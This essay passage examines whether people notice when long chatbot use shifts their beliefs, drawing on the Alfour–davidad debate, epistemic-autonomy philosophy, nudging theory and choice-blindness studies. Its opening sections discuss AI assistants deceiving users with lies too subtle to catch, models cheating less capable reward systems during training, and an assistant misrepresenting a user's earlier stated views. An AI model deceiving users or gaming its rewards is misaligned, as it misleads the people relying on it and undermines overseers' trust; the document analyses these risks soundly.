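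He also describes how Ruth could tell the two apart. If she pushes back on a couple of crude lies and no subtler ones follow, that suggests the assistant has grasped what lying is and stopped. If the lies grow subtler until she can no longer find any, the assistant has probably only become too subtle for her to catch. Both cases end with her finding no lies, so she would need a record of the ones she caught and how hard each was to spot.

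This is better evidence than the silence alone, but it isn't decisive, because an assistant might go straight from lies she can easily catch to lies she can't catch at all. Suppose the chance of seeing no subtler lies is 90% if the assistant has stopped lying and 30% if it has only become harder to catch. Seeing none is then three times as likely if it has stopped, so the odds that it has stopped rise from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1.

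A check that doesn't depend on what Ruth notices would be better still. She could give the week's replies to a pension specialist who would catch 80% of the deceptions that get past her. If the specialist finds none either, the odds in favour of honesty rise from 2:3 to 2:0.6, a probability of about 77%. If the specialist finds four, Ruth knows that her own failure to notice any was very weak evidence of honesty.

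davidad answered that he never claimed the deceptions stop. He still encounters subtle ones every day. This clears him of the particular mistake Alfour describes, since he isn't arguing from silence. It shows that he can still catch some deceptions, but not how many he misses.

davidad attributes the deceptions to brittle reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for results. He thinks it goes wrong when the system handing out the rewards is less intelligent than the model, because the model can then earn them by cheating. He believes he can perceive a much more truth-seeking tendency underneath, and he expects it to win out as models increasingly improve themselves. Alfour might well call the brittle training an epicycle, but it has a consequence that others can check. In the dialogue, davidad says that coding in particular brings out a cheating personality because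 of how developers train models to code. If so, models should deceive less when they are not coding. Alfour reports that the Claude Opus models deceive him in ordinary chats as well as in a coding tool. A count of deceptions in both settings, by people who did not know which theory it would favour, would be more useful than either man's impression.

The same arithmetic applies when Ruth looks for changes in herself. She would report "I notice no change in my thinking" if nothing had changed, but also if her standards and her memory of the first evening had shifted together. A more unusual AI style is useful to the extent that it makes the second case less likely. Suppose she starts with even odds that she has drifted. If she has, there is a 90% chance she would notice nothing after a month with a polite assistant, but only a 50% chance after a month with an oracle. If she then notices nothing,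 the probability that she has drifted falls to 47% with the assistant and 33% with the oracle. Some experiments bear on the chance of missing drift with a polite assistant, but nobody appears to have measured that chance with an oracle.

### A change of mind that both theories predict

davidad's own change of view about AI risk shows how hard it can be to tell learning from drift, even with an unusually good record. davidad is David Dalrymple, who until 2026 directed a British government research programme, Safeguarded AI. It was built on the assumption that no one can trust a powerful AI, so engineers must contain it and let out only work that carries a proof of its own correctness. He has since become one of the field's more prominent optimists.

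In Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), a companion dialogue, he recalls writing about 14 years earlier that he was not worried about AI risk, because he thought minds were naturally drawn towards something better than mere human values. He later retracted those comments. He says in the dialogue that the Go program AlphaGo changed his mind when it beat the champion Lee Sedol, which suggested that a machine could become strategically formidable without becoming wise. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he instead credits AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without any human games. He draws the same lesson in both accounts but attributes it to different events, and people's memories of why they changed their minds often vary in this way.

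His view began to move back in 2025. He had asked of each new model whether it was becoming wise, and had always answered no until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which seemed to be heading in the right direction. He put the remaining risk at 5–8% in the companion dialogue, which he still called unacceptable, and at under 5% in the interview. He is now tempted to reinstate the old comments he had retracted.

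One of davidad's reasons is that current models learn from almost all human writing before anyone trains them to pursue goals, so, unlike AlphaGo Zero, they start with a fair grasp of what people mean by goodness. He also points to research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code also began praising Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of a single scale, so training on good conduct should move a model's whole character toward good. He adds that companies have a commercial reason to avoid misaligned models, because they don't sell.

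But he gives more weight to his own conversations with models than to any of this. He says the evidence from them is so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that he can't transfer it to anyone else, and he urges people to get their own.

The first possibility is that davidad has learned something true. An expert who spends thousands of hours with models would see what outsiders miss but struggle to explain it, as an experienced doctor may struggle to explain why a patient looks ill. Davidad's old comments would show that he held the optimistic view long before any chatbot could have suggested it. He would also be able to tell good models from bad ones, and he does criticise some, calling OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction.

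Much of this would look the same if his thinking had drifted instead. Alfour thinks models amplify leanings that a person already has, so he would expect a return to an old belief. davidad's firm preferences among models might be tastes formed by long exposure, and so might not track wisdom. A conviction that came from the conversations would also be hard to pass on to someone who had not had them.

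davidad says Gemini 2.5 Pro was so good that he began to make progress on questions about moral truth that he had shelved years before. The model he was judging for wisdom was thus helping him think about whether there are moral truths to be wise about. A wise adviser would be useful in this way, but the same kind of help could let an influential adviser shape the standard by which its user judged it.

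One forum reader, who regarded davidad as among the people who understand AI risk best, found his change of view strange and surprisingly little discussed. The reader wrote that either models had persuaded a very careful researcher of something false, or he was right and the technical problem of making AI safe was more or less solved. The reader found both possibilities astonishing and suggested keeping a reserve of safety researchers who never talk to models, noting that davidad recommends much the same. Someone replied with a more ordinary explanation, that conversations with models might be some evidence that future ones will be safe and davidad might be overconfident about it, as people often are. The reader granted that conclusive evidence either way was unlikely, and later added davidad's own words to the post in case the summary had been unfair to him.

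davidad's theory also makes it hard to learn anything from a model's opinion of it. An AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, wrote the introduction to the interview. In it the model agrees with one of davidad's claims, then points out that this agreement is equally likely if models have grasped something real about goodness and if they are faithful mirrors of what wise-sounding people approve.

Anyone who follows davidad's advice to gather evidence from long conversations will undergo the exposure that Alfour thinks distorts judgment. Other people can still assess the parts of davidad's case that don't require it. The quality of the research on emergent misalignment, for example, doesn't depend on who cites it. Alfour also says which impressions he would accept, such as those of someone who had put models through many realistic moral situations and classified how they acted. And davidad predicts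 that confusion about what morality is, and about its classic dilemmas, will have largely dissolved by 2032. If that happens, people will still have to check that it isn't merely because they have all been talking to the same models, a possibility Alfour raises when he asks for solutions that do not spread "through mass LLM psychosis".

### Measuring the change from outside

If people are poor judges of how an AI has affected them, someone else could measure the effect. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, posting as jsteinhardt (2026), argues for this in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*. He defines cognitive security as people's ability to maintain control over their beliefs and actions. He argues that AI already threatens it, and his examples go well beyond gradual changes in how people think. He cites reports of people with no history of mental illness who became delusional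 after long chatbot conversations. He also cites a fraud in which criminals used live deepfaked video to impersonate staff of the engineering firm Arup and tricked an employee into wiring them 25.6 million dollars.

Many of the people harmed so far are children, elderly people or people with earlier mental health problems. Steinhardt expects the risk to spread to more of the population as systems improve. He wants researchers to build tests of how AI systems affect their users' minds, and evaluators independent of the developers to run them. Simulated people, computer models that respond to an AI roughly as a human would, could make it cheap to test each new system. Large studies of real people would show whether the simulations are accurate and detect effects that take months to appear.

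Those long studies matter most for studying drift. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the European think tank CFG, describes how effects that look limited in a single exchange can compound over time. A one-evening test could easily miss a small influence that would matter a great deal after forty evenings.

One commenter objected to the word "control", arguing that people have never fully controlled their beliefs and can only influence them, as mentors, friends and advertisers also do. The commenter thought people should be free to challenge each other's views, but should know about and consent to material designed to change their own. The correction is fair and makes the aim more realistic. But it leaves a gap, because much of the influence in a month of chat isn't designed by anyone, and Ruth can't consent to a change that nobody has described to her. A published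 measurement could help her learn beforehand what tends to happen to people who use the assistant as she does.

Another objection was that a company could use an accurate simulation of how AI affects people to adjust its model until the simulated users responded as it wished. Steinhardt agreed that this is an important danger and said he thinks about it a fair amount. But he pointed out that the simulations would capture only short-term responses, and that a company with many users can already optimise for those by experimenting on its users directly. Simulations allow like-for-like comparisons between models and make it possible to test a model without access to many users, which helps outside evaluators more than large companies.

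His reply is convincing about the large companies, but less so about those without many users to experiment on, such as a small company, a government or a gang of fraudsters. They would benefit from a simulation for the same reason an evaluator would. The reply also doesn't cover the long-term studies. A record of what influences people over months could be useful to anyone who wanted to influence them, though AI companies already have years of their users' conversations.

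Commenters also doubted that anyone could run such studies ethically, since few people would agree to months of exposure to something that might make them delusional. The reply was that researchers could instead ask people to stop using chatbots. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random subset of users to give up Facebook and measured what changed. A similar study of chatbots would compare people who stopped with people who carried on. It would not show what people were like before they first used one, and a commenter worried that researchers would soon struggle to find anyone who never had. The people davidad hopes will stay away from models could serve as a comparison group, although people who choose to avoid AI probably differ from those who use it every day.

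What a study can conclude about a chatbot also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Tappin observes in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that an ordinary chatbot may look sycophantic next to anonymous strangers on Reddit, but much less so next to a sympathetic spouse. Ruth's assistant might look like a bad influence compared with a month of her sister's objections, but a good one if she would otherwise have spent those thirty evenings worrying alone.

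## The view that relying on AI can be compatible with thinking for oneself

Alfour thinks that people who take no precautions are captured by whatever they spend time with. But Ruth has depended on other people for nearly everything she knows. For example, she has never measured how quickly the liver breaks down a drug. She took the figures from textbooks, whose authors took them from researchers they had mostly never met. If this kind of dependence ruled out thinking for oneself, nobody would think for themselves, with or without AI.

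The University of Oxford's *Epistemic Autonomy* project, a collaboration with the University of Glasgow, examines the puzzle that people want to make up their own minds but also defer to those who know more, such as doctors and mechanics. During the pandemic, both health authorities and people who rejected their advice cited experts. Someone who did her own research was unlikely to do better than the experts, but she still had to decide which of them to believe. The project's researchers are exploring how far autonomy is "scaffolded", meaning that people need information, tools and other people to develop and use it.

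An AI could be part of that scaffolding, though it may suit some questions better than others. The project's description suggests that deferring to others about facts is much less of a problem than deferring to them about values. A person can reasonably believe that a vaccine is safe because an expert says so, but it would be odd to believe for the same reason that the community's welfare matters more than the individual's. Ruth's decision involves both facts and values. How a pension transfer works is a fact, while how much security she should give up for a more interesting job depends on what she cares about. The assistant may answer both questions in one paragraph and in the same tone.

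### Epistemic egoism and degrees of autonomy

Kant urged people to use their own reason. Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026), in *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, ask what using one's own reason means when AI can supply an accurate answer immediately, and whether people should even want to do it.

Epistemic egoism is one way of taking Kant's advice. In its extreme form, as philosophers commonly use the term, a person never treats someone else's word as a reason to believe anything. An extreme egoist in Ruth's job would have to repeat the drug trials before she filled a prescription. A weaker form lets her rely on another person's word if she has her own evidence that the person is reliable, much as she might use a thermometer after testing it. This is more sensible, but most of her evidence about people also comes from other people. Ruth trusts the hospital's cardiologist because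 a medical school trained him and a regulator licensed him, but she hasn't investigated either institution. She also relies on her own memory and reasoning without first proving that they work, so it is hard to see why she should demand proof that other people are reliable.

Bracker and van Woudenberg reject both forms. They suggest that epistemic autonomy has several typical features, each of which a person can have to a greater or lesser degree. The features are working things out for oneself, trusting others with good reason, forming beliefs without bypassing one's own cognitive abilities, and believing conscientiously.

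An invented medical question shows how these could apply. Ruth's sister looks after their father, who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. His doctor has prescribed the antibiotic clarithromycin for a chest infection, and the sister asks a chat assistant whether he can take both. It replies that the antibiotic can strengthen the warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, so he may need extra blood tests.

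She has worked out very little for herself, apart from thinking to ask. Whether she has good reason to trust the answer depends on what else she knows. The assistant's good writing is a poor reason, but she has a better one if the leaflet in the packet gives the same warning. The belief has not bypassed her abilities, because she read the explanation and understood why bleeding would be dangerous. It would have bypassed them more if weeks of chat had just left her with a feeling that antibiotics are bad. She is also conscientious enough to ring the pharmacy before giving her father the first tablet. She therefore has a fair degree of autonomy for someone who took her answer from a machine.

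If Ruth typed the same question and got the same reply, her autonomy would be higher still, because she knows about the interaction and would spot a mistake. Bracker and van Woudenberg make this point with Agnes, who uses the writing assistant Grammarly. At nine she has minimal autonomy when using it, but as a professional editor she keeps a high degree. The difference lies in her abilities and her understanding of AI. Ruth is like the editor when she asks about warfarin and much more like the nine-year-old when she asks about a software company's accounts. The app looks the same in both cases, so she may not notice the change in her position.

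A person can also be strong in one feature and weak in another. If the sister had ignored the assistant and spent the evening working out her own answer from forum posts, she would have done more of the thinking but had less reason to trust her sources, and her father might have been worse off. A list of features doesn't include a way to combine them, so there may be no exact answer to how autonomous she was. Knowing which feature is weak is still useful, because a person who trusts too easily needs different help from one who has stopped working anything out.

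Bracker and van Woudenberg also identify "autonomy self-deception", in which a person becomes dependent on a tool while still believing in her competence. If Ruth has not weighed up a decision without the assistant for a month, she may still sincerely say she could whenever she liked. Their remedy is calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as it deserves. They acknowledge this is hard with AI, because users cannot see how it reaches its answers.

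### Lost skills and altered values

A person can have excellent reasons to trust a source and still wonder whether the belief she forms from it is really her own. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026), a conference paper, treats this as a separate problem from testimony and trust, one that philosophers have explored less.

*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) divides autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence covers the abilities a person needs to decide well, such as memory, planning and informed judgment. Authenticity requires that the values and motives behind their decisions are their own. The paper applies both to particular domains, so a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system might lose autonomy in diagnosis while keeping it everywhere else.

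One threat to competence arises while a person uses the system. Most tools show when something is wrong. A damaged shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist will pause an MRI scan if she sees that the patient has stopped holding their breath, because the image would be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give such warnings. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this disrupts metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking, because nothing prompts the user to doubt at the right moment. Ruth might then rely on the assistant when she should question it, or question it when it is right.

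Competence can also fade as people practise less, but Buijsman and colleagues do not think this is always bad. A programmer who has forgotten how to write some kinds of code may produce better programs with an AI than she did alone. She has given up control of one task but become better at achieving the larger goal, as most people did when they stopped doing long division by hand.

They point out that the comparison with a calculator has limits. Calculators are far more reliable than AI, and their serious failures are easier to spot. The programmer still needs to understand code well enough to tell whether a program works, find out what went wrong and think of new things it could do. So her loss is harmless only while she can still judge the result. Someone who never learned to program would be in a worse position because she couldn't judge it. Experiments are needed to find out how much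 skill people actually lose.

Changes in values are harder to excuse. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a manager who uses an AI filter to cut 250 job applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, she may act against her own commitment to fairness without knowing it. If she came to care less about fairness after some years with the filter, her decisions would match her values again, and nothing would be wrong under a theory that required only this match. Buijsman and colleagues therefore look at how a person came to have her values, and propose as a minimum condition that she must, in principle, be able to become aware of a change in them, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is.

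The programmer can tell whether her trade was worth it because she still wants good software and can see whether she is getting it. The problem with endorsement returns when values change. If Ruth comes to care less about her patients, she will no longer see losing daily contact with them as a drawback of the new job. Buijsman and colleagues add that altered values are difficult to repair, because the person has to choose between two competing sets and may resist going back. They think lost competence is easier to restore, sometimes just by taking the AI away.

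Their condition about awareness is unclear. A friend with the transcripts could make Ruth aware of almost any change, so if "in principle" includes such help, nearly every change meets the condition. If it means that Ruth would notice unaided, the condition rules out much of ordinary growing up, since few people notice themselves becoming more patient. They also say that people can detect barriers to competence more easily, for example by introspection. This is hard to reconcile with autonomy self-deception, because a person who is wrong about her own abilities may not discover that by introspection.

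To protect authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues recommend "positive friction", design choices that interrupt an interaction so that the user stops to reflect. They think friction could make people more aware of changes in their values, but say it needs more testing. A strange AI voice could be one kind of friction, and this is probably the closest that academic work on autonomy comes to this report's central idea.

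They also want systems to adapt to the user's values rather than the reverse. This would help people whose culture has had little influence on today's models. But it could make drift worse if the assistant adapted to a passing mood as though it were a settled preference.

### When a belief becomes harder to revise

AI may also get in the way when someone is trying to change her mind. Coeckelbergh discusses Claire, a character he borrows from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Claire is white and grew up among racists, who taught her that white people are superior. She later learns that science doesn't support this belief and wants to be rid of it. Coeckelbergh asks what happens if she tries to shed it in an environment full of AI.

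Besides targeted propaganda and one-sided social media feeds, he describes a less familiar danger. AI makes statistical information very easy to get, and Claire might come across a correlation between skin colour and success in her society. The correlation doesn't show what causes it, which could be racism itself, but she may take it as a reason to keep her old belief.

Coeckelbergh says that Claire can keep the belief without effort, but dropping it takes work. The work is harder because the belief is part of the story she tells about who she is, so she has to become a somewhat different person as well as correct an error. He does not think people should question themselves all the time. A man telling his partner that he loves her, for example, does not need to stop and examine whether it is true.

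Ruth could end up in a milder version of Claire's position. By the third week she may have started describing herself as someone who has outgrown the hospital. If she then reads something worrying about the company, she has to revise that description as well as her estimate of the company's chances. A chat assistant can also make revising easier, because Ruth can ask for the best case for staying and get it within seconds, while Claire has to search for views her feed leaves out. But Ruth has to think of asking, and she is least likely to do so when she feels sure.

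Coeckelbergh wants schools to teach people digital skills and how they form beliefs when they use AI. He also wants governments to regulate the companies and states that could use AI for manipulation, and to address the wider inequalities that leave some people with less control over what they believe.

### Nudging by AI

Coeckelbergh compares the effect on Claire to nudging, which means steering people's choices without removing any options. For example, a supermarket nudges customers by putting organic food where they will see it first. Koralus (2025) builds a much larger argument on this comparison in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*.

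Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks people will need AI to cope with a growing number of complicated choices. Those who refuse it may lose what he calls agency, the ability to pursue their goals effectively, especially if their competitors use it. But he also wants people to keep their autonomy, which they may lose to a kind of "autocomplete for life" if they let AI frame all their choices.

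A standard example of a nudge is an employer enrolling staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of nudge theory, argues that objecting to nudges in general is pointless, because every choice has to be presented in some form. Koralus replies that even if some default is unavoidable, nobody has to design it to steer people, just as an old city can have a layout that nobody planned. He also doubts that framing is as powerful as popular books suggest, since many choices come out much the same however they are worded.

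Koralus thinks AI makes nudging more dangerous partly because it can treat each person differently. People who all see the same warning label on a fizzy drink can argue about whether it should be there, but if an AI frames the choice differently for each of them, they have no common experience to argue about. He says a general notice that the AI may contain nudges would be about as useful as a cookie banner.

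His other main objection is that even a good default can keep people from learning what they will need to know if it stops being good. Until the 1990s, employees in Europe and the United States commonly expected a pension that needed little or no planning, so accepting what the employer offered was a sensible habit. When the schemes changed, people who had never needed to think about retirement were probably less able to adapt. An AI that hides options its designers consider poor could have the same effect on decisions of every kind, because users would have fewer chances to discover that the designers were wrong.

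Koralus adds that people discover what they value partly by making decisions. If an AI takes part in every decision, it may shape the standards its users judge it by, including their view of whether they should keep using it. He fears that nudging on this scale could turn soft paternalism into "soft totalitarianism".

The argument is strongest where one authority controls the AI and has a view about how people should live. Nobody at the company that built Ruth's assistant has a view about whether she should leave the hospital. But outsiders may also be able to influence what it tells her. Koralus mentions agencies that already sell help with appearing in ChatGPT's responses, and a small software company looking for recruits could hire such an agency.

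### An AI that asks questions

Koralus wants AI to work more like a good philosophy tutor, and illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. Suppose someone thinks knowledge is a true belief that one has good reason to hold. A tutor asks about a man who looks at his watch at noon and correctly believes that it is noon, without realising that the watch has stopped. Most people conclude that the man doesn't know the time, so they have to give up the definition. Although the tutor asked the question, they worked out the answer and changed their minds themselves.

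Koralus calls the aim "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still make it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. He imagines ordering dinner in a hurry. He would normally choose fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would choose the same if he thought about it longer. A large sign showing what is most popular today might make him order that instead, out of fear of missing something. He would not stand by that reason if anyone asked, so the sign has moved him away from equilibrium even though it removed no options.

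In Ruth's case, such a system might ask what she would have to see in the company's accounts to turn the job down. She would realise that she had never looked at them. This question goes further than asking whether she endorses the way her view has changed, because it can bring up something she has stopped thinking about. But if her standards have slipped, she may reply that the accounts don't matter much and reach equilibrium too early.

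Much depends on who chooses the questions. Koralus accepts that a tutor's own opinions will guide which questions the student considers, though the student is free to answer them differently. A system that asked Ruth eight questions about her career and none about the company's finances could influence her thinking considerably without stating an opinion. Koralus thinks the questions should come from communities of people seeking the truth about a subject. For Ruth, that might include people who have worked for small software companies.

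He also recognises that a sophist, someone who argues to win, can ask the same questions as a philosopher. In his keynote at the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI*, he says that only the aim of the conversation ultimately distinguishes the two. Ruth cannot tell that aim from the questions. He concludes that an AI may need some autonomy to support its user's, since it could not otherwise seek the truth. Someone who shares Alfour's worries would find this alarming, because an AI with its own view of the truth might be better at changing Ruth's.

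Koralus's proposal is in some tension with his complaint about personalised nudges. The AI tutor would also be highly personal, and its conversations would be private, so other people would find it hard to see how it was influencing anyone. Koralus tries to address this by letting users own and control their systems and choose among competing ones. That would limit what a government or company could do, but it would do less to stop users from choosing the tutor that asks the gentlest questions.

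### A disagreement about relying on ChatGPT

The comments under *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* include an exchange about how much reliance is too much. Salamon wrote that she would be wary and would change something if language models came to meet a large part of any of her important relationship needs, such as company, being understood, or talking through a confusing personal problem. This had not happened so far.

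A commenter asked why it would worry her. ChatGPT already met a large part of the commenter's need for company and for help with confusing problems, and had been especially useful for personal organisation, athletic coaching and thinking about life goals. The commenter did not see this as a problem. They kept ChatGPT's limitations in mind, discussed the same subjects with friends and professionals, thought about them alone, and kept forming relationships with other people.

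Salamon answered that she was not saying nobody should do it. She thought there was some truth in the saying that people become the average of the five people they spend the most time with. She therefore expected that conversation with anything that met a large share of her social needs would be more likely to change her beliefs, preferences and sense of how people normally behave.

She gave two reasons why such a change could be bad. The first was that language models have an unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and people have had little time to develop customs for dealing with them. Toddlers and puppies also lack some parts of good character, she said, but they are not skilled enough to manipulate an adult very deeply. The second was the balance of power. A model survives by pleasing its user and has no separate life to go home to. Chief executives and famous people often lose touch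 with reality when everyone around them says yes, and she thought that socialising mainly with something in that position carried a similar risk.

The commenter argues that ChatGPT has not replaced anything. This answers the fear of isolation well, and other people could check it by seeing whether the commenter still phones friends. It is a weaker answer to Salamon, who worried about gradual changes in what a person believes and prefers. Someone who had changed in that way might still have plenty of friends and feel well aware of the system's limitations. But Salamon offers only a proverb and an analogy with powerful people to suggest that such changes happen. Neither shows how large the changes would be for someone who also talks to friends and professionals, so the commenter could be quite safe.

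### Where dependence would become harmful

Those who defend reliance on AI still think it can go wrong. Bracker and van Woudenberg think this happens when trust no longer depends on good reasons. Buijsman and colleagues would stop excusing the programmer if she could no longer tell good code from bad in work that mattered. Both views concern the ability to assess the source. Ruth still has that ability when she asks about drugs, and someone could test it by slipping a few wrong answers about drug interactions into the replies and counting how many she catches. She never had much of it for company accounts, so using the assistant has not weakened it, but she lacks the protection that makes reliance safe.

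A loss of alternatives would worry both sides too. The commenter's case would fail if the friends and professionals disappeared. Buijsman and colleagues mention users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who said they could no longer go for a walk without it. Koralus would want Ruth to be able to go elsewhere, and Coeckelbergh would want her to keep hearing views that her usual sources leave out. Salamon is stricter and would be uneasy if someone got a large share of their company from AI, even if they still had human friends.

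The two sides differ most over unchosen changes in values, which neither would welcome. The contented user sees no reason to cut back without some sign that a change has happened. Salamon and Alfour expect the amount of contact alone to cause change, and would take precautions before any sign appeared. Which position is more reasonable depends largely on how often people's views change without their noticing.

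## Whether people notice when their opinions change

Psychologists were studying how well people notice changes in their own views long before chatbots existed. They usually measure a person's view, try to change it, measure it again, and ask the person whether and how it changed. The closer the answer is to the measured change, the more aware the person was of being influenced.

Ruth could be wrong about the change itself, for example by believing that she was always fairly confident in the software company. She could also notice the change but misjudge its cause. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), Wu describes an old experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they instead cited differences they thought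 they had seen.

### Misremembering an earlier view

In 1970 the psychologists Daryl Bem and H. K. McConnell published an experiment in which students wrote essays against their own view. Afterwards, the students tended to remember their earlier views as closer to their new ones than they had been. Bem argued that people partly work out their attitudes from their own behaviour, especially when their inner sense of those attitudes is weak or unclear. Ruth has spent thirty evenings typing out reasons for leaving the hospital. If she asks herself how much she wants to go, she may treat all that typing as strong evidence that she does, even though the assistant suggested many of the reasons.

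If Bem is right, people who are reminded of their original view should change it less, because they no longer have to infer what they think from their behaviour alone. A rival theory, cognitive dissonance, holds that people change their attitudes to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Greenwald (1975) explains that this theory predicts more change after a reminder, because a vivid memory of the old view increases that discomfort. So remembering an earlier opinion may not keep a person from changing it.

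Three years after Bem and McConnell, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students about bussing, the practice of sending children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, according to *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, a popular account of the experiment, each student joined a discussion with others who shared their view. The group also included one person who was secretly working for the researchers and argued hard for the opposite side. The students tended to move towards that person's position. *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) reports that they then remembered their first answers as closer to their new view than those answers had been.

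Wolfe and Williams ran a similar test with reading instead of discussion. At the start of a semester, American psychology students filled in an online survey that asked, among many other things, whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Six to 11 weeks later, students who had given fairly firm answers came to a laboratory and read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side. They rated their current belief on the same nine-point scale and handed in the sheet. Then they tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of the semester. The two experiments had 128 and 117 students.

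In the table, 1 is the firmest possible commitment to the side a student started on, and 5 is undecided.

| Group | First answer | After reading | Remembered first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing article | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting article | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing article | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting article | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

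In both experiments, the opinions of students who read an opposing article shifted by nearly 1.8 points on average. The students recalled a shift of only 0.44 points, about a quarter of the actual change.

Part of this error probably has nothing to do with persuasion. Wolfe and Williams had picked students with firm answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even if nothing happens in between. The students who read an article supporting their own side also ended up slightly nearer the middle, and remembered having started there. Subtracting their figures from those of the students who read an opposing article leaves a change of about 1.4 points that came from the opposing article. The students who read it failed to remember about 0.9 points of that change, or roughly two-thirds.

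The students still missed a lot of the change in their opinions. In the earlier model of a moving baseline, Ruth's memory closed a fifth of the gap after each session. The students' memories closed much more of it after a single article, although the weeks since the survey must have contributed.

Wolfe and Williams offer two explanations, which could both be true. The article was fresh in the students' minds, so they may have reconstructed their old belief from what came to mind most easily. They may also have assumed that their beliefs about such things are stable, and so relied on their present belief to infer the earlier one. In other research, the same team asked some people to recall their old belief before stating their current one, and the order made no difference.

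Wolfe and Williams found no sign that reading carefully helped students remember their earlier opinions. Students who recognised more of the article's sentences, or could list more of its evidence, did no better. Ruth might therefore understand every argument the assistant gives her and still forget what she used to think.

Ruth might do better than the students. Most of them probably had no children, and Wolfe and Williams suspect that some made up their first answer on the spot. Ruth has thought about her work for years, and she remembers evenings when she was afraid the company would fail. She may also remember what she did, such as asking a friend for the name of someone who used to work there. This gives her much more to remember than a number on an old survey would.

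The students may also have been right to change their minds, since the article they read described evidence they had not seen before. Their mistake was in judging how much their opinions had changed.

People can also report a change that didn't happen. In experiments on polarisation, people who read arguments on both sides of a controversial issue often say afterwards that they have become more convinced of their original view, but Wolfe and Williams point out that ratings taken before and after generally don't show this. If Ruth says the assistant has strengthened her love of hospital work, she could be as wrong as if she had said nothing changed.

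### Defending a choice one never made

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden tested how well people know their own views by showing them two photographs of faces and asking which was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give the person the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. People objected to only 13% of the swaps. In the other cases, they usually gave reasons for picking a face they had not picked. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

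In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same thing with moral opinions, which may matter more to people than a preference between two strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). Some of the statements were printed on a slip of paper attached to the first page. When people turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of those statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden would turn back to find that they had apparently agreed it should be permitted.

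Researchers asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them, after two of the answers had been changed to mean the opposite of what the participant intended. Participants corrected 44% of the reversals on abstract principles and 50% of those on current issues such as surveillance. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued fluently for it.

People who described their moral opinions as strong in general were no better than anyone else at noticing the reversals. They were more likely to notice when they had answered the particular question firmly, but even when they had marked one end of the scale, people missed 31% of the reversals. Ruth's confidence that she knows her own mind would therefore be a poor guide to whether she would notice such a change.

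Choice blindness differs from drift, in which opinions change gradually. Here, someone had altered the record of these people's opinions, and many of them trusted the record. The same could happen to Ruth. If her assistant remembers earlier conversations, it might begin one evening by saying that since she has decided security matters less to her now, they should look at the salary. If she had only wondered aloud about security, she might accept the summary and start finding reasons for it.

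Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tested whether altering people's survey answers could affect how they intended to vote. During a Swedish general election, they changed people's replies to a political survey to place them in the opposite camp. People noticed no more than 22% of the changes. After discussing the altered answers and hearing a summary of their score, some shifted their voting intentions.

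Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated an earlier experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election and only partly confirmed its findings. Trained magicians altered the answers of 56 people in Buenos Aires, who caught 40% of the changes. In a much larger online version, people let 55% of 4,848 changes stand. Nobody in Buenos Aires who had intended to vote for one of the candidates switched. Online, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

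Some of the voters in Buenos Aires said they felt too strongly to vote for the other side. Others decided the questions had missed what they really believed. Ruth might likewise accept a wrong account of what she thinks about salaries without giving up her view that she belongs in patient care. Each experiment lasted one session, so the experiments don't show whether many small errors would eventually affect a larger commitment.

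Wu applied the method to text written by AI. He asked 50 people to read pairs of AI replies and select the better one, the same kind of judgment that developers use to train assistants. Four times for each person, he presented the rejected reply as the chosen one and asked the person to justify choosing it. People detected 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person chose a reply explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with Venus. When shown the other reply, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, the person praised it for being specific and accurate.

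Wu's participants had little reason to care about these answers, because the questions were other people's. Ruth would surely notice if the assistant's advice changed from staying at the hospital to leaving, but she might not notice if the assistant replaced one of her five reasons for leaving with a similar one.

### Noticing without reporting it

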